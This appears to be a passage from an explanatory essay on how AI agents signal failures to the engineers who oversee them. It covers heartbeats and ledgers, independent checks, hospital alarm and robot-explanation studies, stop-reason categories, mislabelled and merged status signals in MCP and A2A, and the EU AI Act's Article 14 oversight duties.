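The heartbeat, progress reports and ledger can disagree, and how they disagree helps to locate the fault. If the heartbeat continues but progress reports have stopped, the agent may be stuck or waiting. If progress reports continue but the ledger shows no refunds, the agent may be looping, or its payments may not be getting through. If the heartbeat has stopped but the ledger shows the refund, the agent probably crashed after paying.

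Progress reports are useful only if they change as work gets done. MCP tasks carry the time of their last update, but a server need not refresh it often. In Vaswani's demonstration, a task finished normally 30 seconds after it began, but when the client checked partway through, the last update time was still the time the task was created. An operator who treated an old timestamp as a sign of a hang would have cancelled a healthy task.

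A count of the agent's steps has the opposite weakness, because it keeps rising during a loop, as it would have for the agent that called a calculator 86 times. Counting results is better. For an agent that moves customer records, the harness could count the records that have arrived in the new database, which would not increase during a loop.

Progress reports are also weaker evidence when the agent writes them, because the same mistake can affect both the work and the report, as it did when the agent confused orders 118 and 181.

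An independent check can greatly reduce the number of failures that go unnoticed. In the earlier example, 6 of the 96 refund jobs that the agent reported as successful had failed. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to check its work, and it repeats its mistake in 5 of the 6 cases. Of the 95 jobs it still calls successful, 5 have failed, or 5.3%. Now suppose the engineer instead consults a ledger that wrongly shows a correct refund for one failed job in 20, regardless of what the agent reported. On average, 0.3 of the 6 failed jobs would pass, and the failure rate among the jobs that pass would fall to about 0.3%.

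Some signals are more independent than others. The harness's log is more reliable than the agent's message, but it may show only that a payment request went out, much as the valve light at Three Mile Island showed only that a command had been sent to the valve. The payment service's ledger shows whether the service made the payment. The customer's bank account shows whether the money arrived, but usually later, and the shop can't normally see that account.

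An outside check also has to verify the right fact. In the broken lamp case, checking the ledger would have confirmed the €350 refund without showing that it was for the wrong item.

The shop can also test the payment service by refunding one cent to a test account every few minutes. If the test refunds succeed while customers' refunds fail, the payment service is probably working and the fault is in the jobs handling the customers' refunds. If both fail, restarting individual jobs is unlikely to help. But a test refund won't detect faults that affect only larger amounts or long conversations, just as a fresh test session couldn't detect the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's break.

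### Evidence from hospitals and robots

Hospital staff can hear an alarm and still not know what it means. In *Audibility and Identification of Auditory Alarms in the Operating Room and Intensive Care Unit*, Momtahan, Hétu and Tansley (1993) tested staff at a Canadian teaching hospital on the alarms from their own workplace. On average, operating-room staff could identify only 10 to 15 of 26 alarms, and intensive-care nurses only 9 to 14 of 23. Some alarms were also hard to hear over other alarms or over surgical saws and drills.

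The staff had worked with these sounds, so familiarity was not enough. A later international standard assigned a short melody to each of several kinds of problem, but the melodies were hard to learn and remember. A tune has no natural connection with a patient's breathing or a drug pump, so staff have to memorise each pairing.

Edworthy and colleagues (2017), in *The Recognizability and Localizability of Auditory Alarms*, designed four new sets of eight alarms for the same problems and compared them with the melodies. People recognised the new alarms more easily, with few exceptions. The most successful set used auditory icons, sounds that resemble what they stand for, such as a heartbeat for a heart problem and rattling pills for a drug problem. McNeer and colleagues (2018), including Edworthy, then found that clinicians in a simulated clinical setting identified the icons faster and more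 accurately than the melodies. A 2020 amendment added auditory icons to the standard.

These studies support the ideas that operators of agents shouldn't have to memorise what a signal means, and that engineers' experience with a dashboard doesn't guarantee that they read it correctly. The size of the benefit may not carry over to agents, because an engineer can read a text label or look up an unfamiliar code, while a nurse who hears an unfamiliar tune has to go and find its source. The alarm studies also measured only whether people could name the problem, not whether they then treated it correctly.

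A robot's explanation of its own failure is more like an agent's failure message. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed people without technical training different kinds of explanation for a household robot's failures in picking up and moving objects. They asked these people to identify each failure and a solution. The most effective explanations described both the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had already done.

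For a refund, the equivalent might read: "Found order 118 and requested €200. The payment service rejected the password, so no money was sent." Unlike "refund failed", this message includes the reason for the failure, which shows the operator what to fix, and the history, which shows that a restart is safe.

Das and colleagues wrote their first explanations by hand, then trained a model to generate them. In a second experiment, set in an office that was not in the model's training data, the generated explanations worked as well as the handwritten ones. Their model predates current language models, which can write far more fluent explanations of far more complicated failures. But a fluent explanation can also be wrong, and an operator is less likely to notice a false account of a long software run than of a robot that has visibly dropped a cup.

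The closest experiment with AI agents, Sheng and colleagues' test of DiLLS, suggests that presentation affects diagnosis, but they had no correct answers to check the diagnoses against. Injecting known faults would provide those answers.

### Too many categories

Giving every fault its own signal can leave operators with more signals than they can identify, as has happened to hospital staff with 26 alarms. Software is also adding more signals. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, lists 15 stop reasons, with separate values for a filtered reply, a guardrail's intervention, a refusal, and limits on turns, output and total tokens.

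Developers who adjust an agent's limits need to know which one it reached. An on-call engineer mainly needs to know whether to wait, restart, check or ask someone. A harness can serve both by showing a few categories named after the action to take, with the exact reason underneath. HTTP error codes have a similar structure. The first digit shows whether the problem lies with the request or the server, and software that doesn't recognise the full code can still act on that digit.

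The drawback of grouping reasons by action is that the designer has to know the right action in advance. A research task that hits its turn limit may need a restart, while a refund task that does so may need a ledger check. The shop should therefore assign the categories for each kind of job rather than copy them from the toolkit.

New categories can also break old software. A sample program in Anthropic's documentation handles five stop reasons individually and treats everything else as an ordinary reply. This works for the current list, but if Anthropic added a reason for, say, an interrupted payment, a harness built on that pattern would present the reply as finished. A safer default is to mark an unfamiliar value as "unknown" and show it to a person.

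### Labels that are wrong

A wrong label can do more damage when it is precise than when it is vague, because people have less reason to check it. An engineer who sees "failed" may look in the ledger, while one who sees "stopped before payment" may restart the job immediately. In the example, the three messages were still much better overall, but all 4 duplicate payments came from a label that was correct in 40 other cases.

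Wrong labels can go unnoticed for a long time. While updating its MCP server for the new version of the protocol, the database company pgEdge found a fault that had been in every release. When a client requested a resource that did not exist, the server returned a success response whose text described an error. Software that checked only the label would have counted those requests as successful.

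Sometimes a label contradicts its content. Anthropic describes responses that are marked as a tool call but contain no call. Claude Code asks the model for the missing call up to twice, then shows an error and ends the turn. A harness can catch some errors with little effort by checking labels against content. For example, it can flag a refund marked "completed" that has no payment reference.

Cancellation labels need to distinguish a request from its outcome. Under MCP's rules for long tasks, a server only has to acknowledge a request to cancel, and it may keep working and even finish the task. A harness that displays "cancelled" as soon as it receives the acknowledgement may therefore mislead the operator. "Cancellation requested" would be accurate until the server confirms that the task has stopped.

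A shop can estimate how often its labels are wrong by injecting faults and comparing each label with the fault that caused it. This test needs no engineers, so the shop can repeat it after every software update. The test won't reveal mislabeled faults that nobody thought to inject, so the shop should also check a random sample of live jobs against the ledger, including jobs marked as successful.

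### Signals lost between layers

A failure signal may pass through a tool, a harness, another company's interface and a dashboard before an operator sees it. Each layer can merge two signals into one, and a later layer can't separate them unless it has other evidence.

Corti, a company that provides AI for healthcare, offers its agents through two interfaces. According to Corti's *Task lifecycle*, one shows the A2A states "rejected" and "authentication required", while the other converts both to "failed" and adds a descriptive message. A customer who uses the second interface and monitors only the state can't tell an agent that will continue once someone logs in from one that has broken down and needs repair.

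In the refund example, a conversion that merged "blocked by filter" with "stopped before payment" would lower the highest possible share of correct actions from 96% to 71%. Restarting would be the best response to the merged signal, but it is wrong for all 25 blocked refunds. The harness would still have identified those refunds correctly, but the conversion would have removed that information before the engineer saw the signal.

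The same label can also mean different things in different systems. In A2A, "rejected" means that the agent has decided not to perform the task. Corti uses it when a customer has run out of credit or configured an agent wrongly. An operator who knew only A2A's definition might look for an objectionable request when the account needed more credit.

Timeouts are especially easy to attribute to the wrong layer. By default, an A2A client that sends a task waits for a reply until the agent finishes or needs something. Ghumare thinks this default is the most likely cause when developers complain that calls to their agents time out at the gateway, the server that passes requests along. The gateway times out during a 20-minute job, and the operator sees an error although the agent is still working.

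If a gateway times out while an agent may still be processing a refund, sending the task again could start a second agent on the same refund. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows agents to detect duplicate messages but doesn't require it. Model Context Protocol classes a timeout raised inside a client's own library as local to that library, so the timeout isn't evidence that the server reported a failure. An error message should therefore name the component that stopped waiting. For example, "Gateway stopped waiting after 60 seconds, agent status unknown" would give the engineer a reason to check the first task's status before sending another.

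The harness needs a task's identifier to check on the task. Model Context Protocol describes this identifier as durable, so a client that crashes can resume checking on the same task after restarting. This works only if the harness saved the identifier somewhere that survived the crash.

A client that loses its connection to an A2A agent and then reconnects may not receive every status message sent in between, and the agent may not have kept them. The specification therefore warns against relying on messages for critical information. A shop that needs to know when a payment went out should store that fact in a permanent record, not only send it in a message.

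The most direct safeguard is to pass the original label along unchanged with any translation. The company should also test the whole chain by injecting a fault in the payment tool and checking what appears on the engineer's screen. Testing each layer separately would miss a conversion like Corti's, because both interfaces work as documented.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law will require some of this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

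The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They need a way to stop the system safely, and they should stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't prescribe particular error labels or a test for them. But an overseer who sees the same "failed" message for a malfunction and a deliberate refusal would struggle to interpret it correctly. A company could use a confusion matrix to show that its overseers can interpret the system's output correctly.

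Amendments known as the digital omnibus postpone these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so companies will still decide whether to provide clear failure signals for most of the agents described here.
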